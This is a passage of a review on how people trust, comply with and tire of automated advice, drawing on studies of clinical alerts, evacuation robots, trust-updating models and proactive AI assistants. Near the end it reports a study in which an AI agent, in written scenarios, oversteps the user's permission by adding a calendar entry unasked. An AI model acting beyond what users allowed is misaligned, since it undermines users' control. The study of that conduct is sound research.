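The over-reliance rate in these cases was 6% (2 of 31), while the under-reliance rate was 77% (51 of 66). People who defend their first answer would show this pattern, though some may not have read the recommendation in the time they had left. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when wrong, because it "forces me to stop and think".

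Clinicians were significantly more accurate on cases with recommendations than on cases without AI support. The recommendations can explain only part of this, because clinicians were already doing better before seeing them. In cases with recommendations, 64% of the final answers clinicians chose during the report, before the recommendation appeared, were right, compared with 56% without AI. With a display that summarised the patient's condition but made no recommendation, 55% of the final answers chosen during the report were right. Accuracy also did not differ significantly between cases with right and wrong recommendations, although it should have if clinicians had been relying on them heavily.

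Showing recommendations sooner would involve a trade-off. Mastrianni and colleagues point out that an early recommendation can stop a team from preparing an unnecessary transfusion, but it is more likely to be wrong because it rests on less information. A later one is more accurate but may not affect what the team does.

Order matters more under time pressure, because hurried people in two experiments described by Mastrianni and colleagues tended to stay with whatever came first. In one, people saw AI predictions at the start, and with less time they were less likely to move away from wrong predictions. In the other, people answered first, and with less time they were less likely to give up their own answers. In a third experiment, on choosing medication under time pressure, people answered faster when the advice came before their own judgement than when it came after, with similar accuracy.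 None of the participants in these three experiments were experts, so trained emergency teams may respond differently.

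## How trust begins, leads to compliance and changes with errors

The experiments on the order of advice mostly averaged people's responses over many cases. But people form an opinion of a system as they work with it, and that opinion can affect how they respond to the next recommendation. It starts to form before they receive any advice.

### Trust before any experience

Few users can inspect how a decision-support system reaches its conclusions. Lee and See argued in *Trust in automation* (2004) that trust guides people's reliance on a system when it is too complex, or events are too unexpected, for them to understand it fully. Hoff and Bashir later reviewed 127 studies in *Trust in automation* (2015) and separated three layers of trust: a person's general tendency to trust machines, the effect of the situation, and what the person has learned about the particular system.

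Researchers use questionnaires to measure people's general disposition to trust machines. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) asked 75 people, before an experiment with a computer aid, questions such as whether they usually trust machines until they have a reason not to. The average score was about 70 out of 100. After 40 rounds with equally reliable aids, people who had scored 10 points higher at the start trusted the aid about 4.5 points more. Disposition may matter less for behaviour, since *Adjust for Trust* cites earlier studies in which it did not predict how much people relied on an AI.

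People also know a system by reputation before they use it. The medical students in the prescribing experiment, for example, had read that the alerts were "highly accurate" before they saw one.

Many people also seem to assume that machines don't make mistakes, an assumption psychologists call the perfect automation schema. As *Algorithm aversion?* (2022) explains, the theory predicts that people will trust a machine highly at first and lose trust sharply after it makes an error. People expect a human adviser to make occasional mistakes and learn from them, but they take a machine's error as a sign of a fault that will recur.

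### Calibrated trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. When someone expects a system to be right 80% of the time, their trust is calibrated if its accuracy is 80%, too high if its accuracy is 60%, and too low if it is 95%. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, describe calibrated trust as a state free of misuse and disuse, which correspond roughly to over-reliance and under-reliance.

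Even calibrated trust does not guarantee good decisions, because a system's accuracy can vary between cases. Suppose a diagnostic system is right for 95% of adults and 50% of children, and two-thirds of patients are adults. It is right 80% of the time overall, so a doctor who expects 80% accuracy for every patient has calibrated trust on average but trusts the system far too much with children. If the doctor alone is right 70% of the time with both groups, following the system for adults and using their own judgment for children gives 87% accuracy, compared with 80% for always following the system.

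### Following a robot that had just failed

In an experiment reported in 2016, people followed a robot's directions in a simulated fire even when it had failed in front of them minutes earlier. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* describes the procedure:

1. A robot with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side led each volunteer to a conference room. A hidden researcher was controlling it.
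2. For some volunteers, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. For several others it stopped moving, and an experimenter said it had broken down.
3. While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm.
4. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building. Exit signs marked a different doorway, the one the volunteer had come in by.

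Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* that all 26 participants in the main experiment followed the robot, including the half who had seen it perform poorly. Another 16 volunteers took part in exploratory tests of different failures. According to R&D World, 37 of the 42 volunteers followed the robot, two waited with it for instructions and three left through the marked exit, so 11 of the 16 in the exploratory tests must have followed it. Some people followed it even when it pointed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture.

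All 13 people in the main experiment who had seen the robot fail still followed it. The sample is small but informative, because if only three-quarters of people would follow a robot after such a failure, the chance of all 13 doing so would be less than 3%.

It is less clear that participants followed the robot because they trusted it. The smoke was in the hallway they had entered by, so leaving another way may have been reasonable. No comparison group faced the smoke without the robot, so nobody knows how many people would have gone to the back exit anyway. The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but they made this guess after seeing the result.

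In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017) asked online participants to find the exit of a virtual maze in two timed rounds. Before each round, participants chose whether a robot should guide them. In two of the three conditions, the robot either took a roundabout route or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. This poor performance reduced self-reported trust by 53%. People who said they trusted the robot were also much more likely to have chosen it (a correlation of 0.745). But participants reported their trust after each round, so some may have given an answer that fitted the choice they had already made.

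Even in the maze, people could be slow to recognise a failure. In pilot tests, some participants spent more than 15 minutes following a robot that searched everywhere except where the exit was.

The two experiments differ in many ways, but much of the contrast may arise because people in the maze decided before each round whether to use the robot, while the volunteers in the smoke had to act at once, with the robot already giving directions. A failure may therefore make people less willing to choose a system without making them much less likely to obey it in an emergency. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports that in a later evacuation experiment with 112 people, 95% followed a robot to a distant, less familiar exit.

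### Trust after one case and compliance in the next

To see whether trust predicts compliance, researchers need to measure trust before the decision. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason gave each participant 30 problems in a row. Participants answered each problem alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. After learning the correct answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10, which measured their trust before the next problem.

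Lay people answered two-option science questions, and doctors chose between four possible diagnoses. The standard version of the AI was right 71% of the time. On their own, the lay people were right 67% of the time and the doctors 74%. Some of the lay people used a version of the AI that was right only 64% of the time and overstated its confidence.

Srinivasan and Thomason compared each trust rating with what the person did on the next problem, using only cases in which the AI disagreed with the person's first answer. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher. Doctors therefore under-relied on the AI more often than they over-relied on it, even when their trust was not low.

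The correlation between trust and the switch rate ranged from 0.80 to 0.95 across the three versions of the task. These correlations use averages for each level of trust, so they are probably much higher than the correlation between individual ratings and individual decisions.

This part of the study does not show that trust caused the errors, because the researchers did not control how much anyone trusted the AI. The high-trust and low-trust decisions came partly from different people. A less skilled doctor might find the AI more useful, trust it more and also be worse at spotting its mistakes. The figures for doctors also rest on few decisions. If the 20 doctors and the AI made independent errors, they would have disagreed on only about 260 problems. The researchers then divided the disagreements by level of trust and by whether the AI was right.

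Asking people to rate their trust does not seem to have changed their behaviour much. In a separate comparison on the science questions, the over-reliance rate was 35% among people who gave ratings and 37% among people who did not.

### Fitting the advice to the person's trust

In further experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason randomly assigned people to versions of the AI that responded to their last trust rating. When the rating was above 8, one version added a counter-explanation, with one or two reasons why its answer might be wrong. For example, a doctor might read that the AI favoured laryngitis but the location of the pain could also suggest tonsillitis.

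In these moments of high trust, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10–23%, depending on the task, and made final decisions 8–20% more accurate. The sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates fell by 19–36%. In at least one task, that sum fell by more than over-reliance did, so people must also have rejected correct advice less often. One possible reason is that language models write less convincing objections to correct answers, in which case the strength of an objection would help people judge the advice.

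Counter-explanations helped less when the AI showed them on every problem. With the overconfident AI, when trust was high, people who always saw counter-explanations did worse than people who never saw them. The first group may have stopped reading the counter-explanations because they appeared every time.

When trust was below 5, another version of the AI gave reasons supporting its answer, and under-reliance in those moments fell by 13–31%. Showing the same reasons on every problem made the doctors less accurate overall.

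Making people wait 10 seconds after seeing the AI's answer also improved their final decisions on the science questions when their trust was high, although the wait gave them no new information. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help. Srinivasan and Thomason did not test either delay on doctors.

The experiments with random assignment are better evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of trust ratings. In the figures for high and low trust, though, the groups may have differed in who reached high trust and when, because an explanation on one problem can change trust on the next. Comparing all disagreements mostly avoids this, and the benefits in that comparison were smaller but still present in almost every case.

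The last experiment replaced the simulated AI with Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from 2024, and tested 30 people with each version on the science questions.

| | Ordinary advice | Advice fitted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance when trust was high | 56% | 42% |
| Under-reliance when trust was low | 65% | 44% |
| Right final answers when trust was high or low | 58% | 68% |

All of these versions depended on people reporting their trust after every problem, which few would do at work. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from information in each session's record, such as how often the AI had recently been right. None of their five methods worked well. The best estimates had a correlation of 0.51 with people's own ratings. The highest F1 score for detecting high or low trust was 0.5. A method with that score might miss half of the moments of high trust and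 be wrong about half of those it identified.

The paper acknowledges that high trust does not always need correcting. If the AI is much more accurate than the user, a counter-explanation could lead the user to reject good advice.

### Algorithm aversion and guarded trust

Not everyone starts with high trust. Researchers have found both algorithm aversion, a preference for human advice over an algorithm's even when the human is no more accurate, and algorithm appreciation, the opposite preference. *Algorithm aversion?* cites one 2019 study in which people were less willing to follow a computer than a human dermatologist before either had given any advice, and another in which people trusted algorithms more for objective tasks such as weather forecasting.

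The paper's own experiment found no preference at first for advice from an algorithm or a person. At a German university, 389 people forecast demand for a product from a chart of past sales, saw a second forecast and could then revise their own. Some read that the second forecast came from an algorithm, others that it came from a colleague. The median weight of advice was 0.49 for the algorithm and 0.42 for the colleague, a difference that could be due to chance.

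Participants then learned how accurate both forecasts had been and did the task again. The table gives the average weight of advice before and after this feedback.

| Advice compared with people's own forecasts | From a colleague | From an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.30, then 0.39 | 0.38, then 0.42 |
| Equally accurate | 0.44, then 0.28 | 0.42, then 0.41 |
| Less accurate | 0.42, then 0.28 | 0.45, then 0.28 |

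When the advice was only as accurate as their own forecasts, people lost interest in the colleague's advice but not in the algorithm's. The perfect automation schema predicts the opposite. Staying interested in the algorithm's advice was also the better response, because the average of two equally accurate forecasts is usually more accurate than either one. But the difference between the advisers appeared in only one of the three groups and was barely significant there (p = 0.05), so the evidence for it is weak.

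People's stated trust in each adviser before the first forecast predicted how much weight they gave the colleague's advice, but not the algorithm's. After one round of feedback, stated trust predicted the weight they gave to both. A questionnaire for new users may therefore be a poor predictor of whether they will comply.

*The Confidence Equation*, in the Journal of Management Studies, reports six studies of credit rating that followed people for longer, over 30 decisions in three sessions. Participants at first treated the AI as a second opinion and stayed closer to their own estimates. With feedback, they relied on it more and became more accurate, but most still settled between their own estimate and the AI's. People with a human adviser stayed slightly closer to their own estimates than people with the AI.

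The participants' first estimates also moved closer to the AI's over time. They may have learned how the AI rates companies, or their estimates may have improved until both sets were close to the truth. If people learn to make judgements the way the system does, asking for their own judgement first becomes a weaker safeguard, because they will tend to make the same mistakes.

Researchers probably disagree about initial trust partly because they measure it in different ways. In these experiments, people always made their own judgement before seeing the advice, which gave them an answer to defend. The volunteers in the smoke had not chosen an exit before the robot pointed to one.

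### How much one success or failure changes trust

In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials. Trust in a pump rose slowly while it worked and dropped sharply after each of its two faults. Yang and colleagues tested whether failures still affect trust more than successes do when failures are common.

The 75 participants looked at 150 pictures and then completed 40 trials. In each trial they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received advice from a computer aid, gave a final answer and learned whether it was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. The table omits two patterns that almost never occurred.

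| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A failure lowered trust about three times as much as a success raised it. At these rates, trust would hold steady if the aid were wrong about a quarter of the time. After the last trial, average trust was 57 for the aid that was right 70% of the time, 74 for the one at 80% and 82 for the one at 90%.

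People lost more trust in the aid when the same failure led to a wrong final answer. When their first answer was right and the advice was wrong, trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched and by 3.7 if they did not. Yang and colleagues interpret this as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how things turned out. Alternatively, people may have switched when they trusted the aid more, and so had more trust to lose.

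Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when the person had first been wrong, but by only 1.2 points when they had already been right. Unnecessary alerts can even reduce trust.

Participants in this experiment always found out whether their final answer was right. At work, people may find out much later or never. Even with feedback, people may not lose enough trust in a poor system. *Dynamics of human trust in recommender systems* (2014) reports two experiments, with 400 people in total, in which participants trusted inaccurate recommendations more than they should have. They lost trust faster when the recommendations were personalised.

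### A model of updating

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe these changes with two running totals. One, *a*, represents good experiences with the system and the other, *b*, represents bad ones. Predicted trust is

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Each success adds a fixed weight to *a*, and each failure adds a fixed weight to *b*. The starting totals represent the trust a person has before using the system. (Formally, trust follows a beta distribution, a standard way of describing uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its average.)

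In the following example, *a* starts at 8 and *b* at 2. A success has a weight of 1 and a failure has a weight of 2. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from an experiment.

| | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| After one failure | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| After four successes | 12 | 4 | 0.75 |
| After eight successes | 16 | 4 | 0.80 |
| After a second failure | 16 | 6 | 0.73 |

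It takes eight successes to restore the trust lost after one failure. A second failure lowers trust less than the first because the person has more experience to weigh it against. Trust therefore becomes more stable with use, as researchers have observed in experiments.

Failures would have a larger effect than successes even if both weights were 1. A success would raise trust from 0.80 to 0.82, while a failure would lower it to 0.73, a change four times as large, because someone who already expects success learns little from one more. With equal weights, a failure has three times the effect of a success when trust is 0.75, which is close to the levels that Yang and colleagues' participants reported. Their result could therefore reflect ordinary learning rather than a tendency to judge machines especially harshly.

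When Guo and Yang fitted the model to data, however, they found that failures generally had the larger weight. People with such weights never reach calibrated trust, however long they use the system. If a system is right a fraction *r* of the time, their trust settles at

*r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

where *s* is the weight of a success and *f* the weight of a failure. With the weights in the example, trust settles at 0.82 for a system that is right 90% of the time, 0.67 for one at 80% and 0.54 for one at 70%. This persistent distrust could still be sensible if failures do much more harm than successes do good.

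The data came from an earlier experiment in which 39 people steered four simulated drones and looked for threats with the help of automatic alerts. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Guo and Yang predicted each person's ratings using the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Their model's typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for Lee and Moray's model from 1992 and 0.139 for a model from 2015. The comparison favours the new model somewhat, because Guo and Yang removed information about users' behaviour from the older models.

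These predictions were much more successful than Srinivasan and Thomason's attempts to infer trust, probably because the model received occasional ratings from the person. Its typical error rose to 0.085 when people gave a rating only every 25 trials. A system might therefore be able to track a user's trust by occasionally asking for a rating, but not from results alone.

The model did not fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung widely throughout, and four almost always reported very low trust, whatever the drones did. For people like these, a better record may not increase compliance.

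### Poor starts and late errors

Trust in a system can fall even as the system becomes more accurate. Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues (2024), in *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, asked people to identify the dominant colour in an image with advice from a system whose accuracy changed over 300 trials. Trust declined when the system's accuracy rose from 50% to 100%, but increased when it rose from 70% to 100%. Rittenberg and colleagues conclude that people should start using a system only once it is reliable enough.

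In Guo and Yang's model, trust can be slow to recover. If the system in the example fails in five of its first ten cases, trust falls from 0.80 to 0.52. It then takes 35 successes in a row to bring trust back to 0.80, and 215 to reach 0.95. Recovery could take even longer in a workplace, where people who have given up on a system may not see its later successes.

A good start can have the opposite effect, which is why the researchers in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions. In the model, though, trust depends only on the number of successes and failures, so ten successes followed by a failure produce the same level of trust as a failure followed by ten successes. The model also treats every failure as equally serious.

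*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) tested both simplifications by showing 364 people how an AI classified 14 images. Participants imagined that they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. The AI either made no mistakes or raised one false alarm about a harmless image. That mistake was minor or severe and came first, last or at a random point. Participants then rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5.

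Trust was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe mistake came last, compared with 3.35 when the last mistake was minor. Some people who saw a mistake on the first image wrote that they came to trust the AI because it got the rest right.

In the military setting, a severe final mistake lowered trust by 0.85 points compared with no mistake. In the social media setting, the drop was 0.55 points and not statistically significant. Freel and colleagues infer that people are less forgiving when more is at stake, but the two drops are too similar to establish this. The combined effect of timing and severity was also no longer significant when they excluded participants who saw no mistakes (p = 0.08).

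Participants rated their trust only once, at the end, so a late mistake was always fresh in their minds and the AI had no chance to make up for it. The experiment cannot show whether the loss of trust would have lasted. Freel and colleagues also cite an earlier robot study in which severe errors damaged trust more at the beginning than at the end.

If late mistakes reduce trust more than early ones, new users could trust two equally accurate systems to different degrees because of the order of the cases. Freel and colleagues warn that a designer could exploit this by arranging a demonstration to end on a success.

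## What unnecessary and badly timed alerts do to later responses

In most of the experiments on trust, the system gave advice on every case, but many systems in practical use stay silent until they detect a possible problem. Many of their alerts are unnecessary, either because nothing is wrong or because the user already knows what to do. People who receive a lot of unnecessary alerts tend to respond less to all alerts, including the ones that matter, which researchers call alert fatigue.

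### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose that 1% of cases need action, and that a system flags 95% of those cases and 10% of the rest. The table shows the results for 10,000 cases.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Action needed | 95 | 5 |
| No action needed | 990 | 8,910 |

Only 95 of the 1,085 alerts (8.8%) are genuine, mainly because the problem is rare. If 10% of cases needed action, just over half of the same system's alerts would be genuine. Detecting every case that needs action would raise the genuine share only from 8.8% to 9.2%. Halving the rate at which the system flags harmless cases would raise it to 16%.

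Designers accept many false alarms to miss as few critical events as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* calls this the fail-safe approach and notes that it usually means setting alarm thresholds very low. About 88% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts were false, close to the 91% in this example.

Ignoring most alerts can be reasonable under these conditions. If each alert takes a minute to check, the user spends about 11 minutes for every genuine one. That may be too long for a reminder about a routine test, but it is well worth it to prevent a fatal allergic reaction. Ignoring most alerts works much better for users who can see at a glance which are irrelevant. A user who instead responds to a random 9% of alerts, to match the share that are genuine, will catch only about 9% of the genuine ones.

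### Acting on an alarm and relaxing without one

An alert from this system is weak evidence of a problem, but silence is strong evidence that all is well, since only about 1 in 1,800 silent cases needs action. Alarm researchers therefore distinguish responses to alerts from responses to silence. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, and reliance as the tendency not to act without an alert. "Reliance" has a narrower meaning here than in "over-reliance", so "reliance on silence" is clearer.

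In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed problems should reduce only reliance on silence. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. The students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a key whenever the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials. One group worked without an aid, and another had a spoken alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were wrong in 40% of trials, and the students in them knew which kind of error to expect.

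For one of these groups, the aid announced all 40 failures but also gave 32 false alarms. These students took 1.69 seconds on average to respond to a real failure after an alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect aid and 0.91 for students with no aid. They acted on 35% of the false alarms. The slow responses suggest that the students were checking the gauge first, which was sensible when 44% of the alarms were false.

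For the other group, the aid gave no false alarms but announced only 8 of the 40 failures. Students responded to its alerts in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as with the perfect aid, so the misses had not reduced compliance. They also caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed. But watching the gauge took attention away from the joystick, and their tracking error was 182, compared with 98 with the perfect aid and 131 without an aid. (The paper's text appears to swap the last two figures.)

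The misses therefore affected only reliance on silence, as the theory predicts, but the false alarms seem to have affected how students responded to both silence and alarms. Students who received false alarms had a tracking error of 243, measured before any alarm sounded. Their aid never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge until it alerted them. Dixon and colleagues suggest that people notice false alarms more than misses and come to distrust the whole system. The students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alarm, which made sense because one came in 72 of the 80 trials. The groups had only eight students each, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations.

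Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In at least one other experiment, misses also reduced compliance a little. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* reports that people ignored warnings from a system with false alarms whether its reliability was high or low. It also cites a study in which people who had learned to ignore a system because of its false alarms were less affected when it missed a hazard. Alert fatigue may therefore protect people from some omission errors.

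### A study of 1.3 million reminders

Alert fatigue has two common explanations. One is overload, in which people receive more alerts than they have time or attention to sort, and too few are informative. The other is habituation, or desensitisation, in which people respond less and less to an alert simply because they have seen it many times. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested both explanations using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

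The records ran from January 2010 to June 2013 and included 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations and cancer screening. A typical clinician received more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about 19% of them. The clinicians also received 326,203 alerts about drug interactions and allergies, and accepted fewer than 1%.

Ancker and colleagues could not judge the value of more than a million alerts individually, so they used repeated reminders as a stand-in for uninformative ones. A reminder counted as a repeat if the same clinician had already received it about the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. The table compares acceptance rates among clinicians below and above the median on three measures.

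| Measure | Reminders accepted, clinicians below the median | Reminders accepted, clinicians above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders per visit (median 3.2) | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats (median 26%) | 25.4% | 17.0% |
| Patients per year (median 790) | 21.7% | 20.7% |

After adjustment for other differences between clinicians, acceptance was 30% lower for each extra reminder per visit and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats. These reductions are relative, so a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders at three per visit would be expected to accept 14% at four and about 10% at five.

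If extra reminders cause this decline, adding a fourth reminder to a visit would reduce the total number accepted as well as the percentage. At these rates, a clinician would accept an average of 0.60 reminders per visit when receiving three, 0.56 when receiving four and 0.49 when receiving five.

To test for habituation, Ancker and colleagues looked at reminders introduced during the study. If habituation were the cause, acceptance should have peaked soon after each reminder appeared and then declined. Only six reminders had enough data, and only one, a flu vaccination reminder for people over 65, followed this pattern. Its acceptance probably fell because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. Acceptance of two other reminders rose slowly for six months and then declined slowly, and the remaining three showed no clear trend.

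### Overload or habituation

Overload and uninformative reminders seem to explain these results better than simple habituation does. Clinicians who received more reminders per visit and more repeats accepted a smaller share of them, but acceptance did not generally fall as a new reminder became familiar. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, so a heavy workload alone does not seem to be the cause.

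The case for overload is weaker than the size of the study suggests, because nobody randomly assigned clinicians to receive more or fewer reminders. Clinicians who received many may have had sicker patients, for whom standard recommendations are less suitable. Ancker and colleagues adjusted for the number of illnesses, but that is a rough measure of how sick a patient is. Ignoring reminders could also cause the higher counts, since an ignored reminder may well reappear at the next visit, adding to both repeats and reminders per visit.

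Contrary to the overload explanation, clinicians were 91% more likely to accept reminders for each additional drug alert they received per visit. Ancker and colleagues suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients explains this. If so, similar differences could have influenced the other results.

The test for habituation also had limits. The clinics had used the same record system since 2003, so clinicians may already have been habituated to reminders in general before the six new ones appeared. Repeated reminders are less informative and more familiar than first reminders, and either difference could explain why clinicians who received more repeats accepted fewer reminders.

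Some other studies did find a decline over time. Ancker and colleagues cite a 2012 study in which doctors' response rate to alerts inviting them to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital through 2.7 million medication alerts in 2016 and 2017. The alerts appeared beneath the prescription without interrupting the doctor. On average, doctors' override rates were 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve, and the increase was larger among doctors who received more alerts.

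Cha and colleagues suggest that a year of use had made doctors familiar with the system and tired of its alerts. But the upward trend strengthened only after about 12 months, whereas simple habituation should have its largest effect early. The study also had no comparison hospital, and Cha and colleagues could not rule out the influence of changes to the alert rules.

A randomised trial could separate the explanations by independently varying the number of alerts and the share that are repeats. If people responded less to a familiar alert even when it remained informative and rare, that would be good evidence of habituation.

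### Rising override rates

Doctors override most alerts about drug allergies, and the override rate rose over time in at least two studies. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 papers. At two large academic medical centres, the override rate rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013, so the share of alerts doctors accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. In a smaller study, overrides rose from 72 of 105 alerts (69%) in 2001 to 341 of 420 (81%) in 2006.

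Fatigue is only one possible reason for rising override rates. Légat and colleagues report that allergy lists often mix true allergies with minor side effects, and that many systems raise an alert for any drug related to one on the list. If the lists grow longer, override rates can rise even if doctors read every alert as carefully as before. When doctors override an alert, they often explain that the patient has tolerated the drug before or that its benefit outweighs the risk. Légat and colleagues found only one study that specifically examined the consequences of overriding these alerts, and harm was infrequent in that study.

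A falling override rate is just as hard to interpret. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate dropped from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. If the pharmacists had been overriding 93 of every 100 alerts, and the hospital removed 50 that they always overrode, they would then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86%, without responding differently to any alert. They would still have 50 fewer alerts to dismiss. To show that the pharmacists had become more attentive, researchers would have to compare their responses to the same kinds of alert before and after the change.

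### What an override shows about trust

An override shows that a person did not follow the alert's recommendation, but not why. The person may distrust the system, have information it lacks, or have dismissed the alert without reading it. In the example where 9% of alerts are genuine, someone with perfectly calibrated trust might override most alerts.

For this reason, *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* (2016) recommends treating compliance as observable behaviour that does not imply trust or any other particular cause. In a 2025 experiment, *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people's trust in an automated adviser correlated with their compliance at 0.45, so differences in trust accounted for only about 20% of the variation in compliance (0.45 squared).

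How people respond to alerts may also depend on what they already know. In Ancker and colleagues' study, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, although both groups accepted fewer than 1%. One suggested reason is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology, so an alert is more likely to tell them something new.

An alert may still be useful even if a doctor quickly overrides it. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia between August 2024 and March 2025 for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026). Some valued certain alerts that they quickly dismissed, because those alerts made them consider a risk with little effort. Judging alerts by their override rate would count these as failures.

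### Right alert, wrong moment

The junior doctors also described correct alerts that came at a bad time. They typically dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another purpose. One doctor gave the example of a prompt to update a resuscitation plan, which may well be necessary but is not a priority for someone looking for something else. Bad timing may also help explain the low acceptance rate in New York, where most reminders appeared when the clinician opened the chart.

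Several doctors described becoming desensitised, contrary to what Ancker and colleagues inferred from their records. They had read alerts carefully at first but later clicked through them automatically, and one compared this to "whack-a-mole". Some became more careful after a mistake or a change of role, but the habit tended to return. The interviews suggest that both overload and habituation occur, but they cannot show how common desensitisation is or how much it affects patients.

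### Unsolicited suggestions from AI assistants

AI assistants that offer help without being asked face the same timing problem. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 15 professional programmers over five days of ordinary work in May and June 2025. The assistant made 229 offers to improve their code. Programmers took up 52% of the offers that came just after they saved a finished set of changes. They took up 31% of the offers that came just after they rejected an edit by the AI, and actively dismissed 62%.

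These rates stayed stable over the five days, so there was no sign of growing fatigue. However, the number of computers in active use fell from 18 to 8, and the people who stopped may have been those who found the offers most annoying. The timing of the offers was also not random, and someone who has just rejected the AI's work may be unwilling to accept more of it at any time.

Better timing can also raise acceptance rates by removing unwanted suggestions. *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions* (2025) describes a system that adjusts the delay before a suggestion according to the programmer's activity and earlier responses. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) reports that over two months, acceptance rose from 4.9% to 18.6% and wasted requests to the model fell by 75%. At the old rate, 1,000 suggestions would have produced 49 acceptances and 951 rejections. If a wasted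 request means a rejected suggestion, the same amount of work under the new system would have produced about 54 acceptances and 238 rejections.

Liu, Karoui and colleagues (2026), in *Sensing What Surveys Miss*, directly controlled when an AI helper offered explanations. Thirty-two people answered general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their skin's electrical activity and their mouse movements. Each person used three versions of the helper. One offered explanations when the signals suggested that the person was struggling, another offered them at deliberately bad times, and the third offered them at random times.

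| Timing of help | Offers accepted | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| When the person seemed to be struggling | 68% | 62% |
| Random | 44% | 55% |
| Deliberately mistimed | 39% | 51% |

People also rated the well-timed helper as significantly more dependable and benevolent, two qualities closely related to trust. The other versions may have been rated lower because they failed to offer help when people needed it, rather than because they offered unwanted help. They offered no help in over 40% of the cases in which people said they needed it, compared with 21% for the well-timed helper. In interviews, 30 of the 32 participants said the helper did not disrupt their work, while some complained of waiting for help that never came.

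People may even prefer flawed help at a convenient time to correct help at a bad one. Oh, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, asked 30 people to judge written scenarios involving an AI agent. They accepted correct help that competed with their current work in 27% of cases, but accepted work done overnight in 98%, even though it would need correcting in the morning. In a separate test, participants read week-long logs and rated their trust in the agent on a five-point scale. Although the agent's work was correct throughout, trust fell by an average of 1.86 points after it overstepped what the user had allowed, for example by adding a calendar entry without asking. Trust rose by 1.27 points when the agent behaved properly again. These ratings concern permission rather than timing, and both tests used written material, so people who are actually interrupted might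 respond differently.

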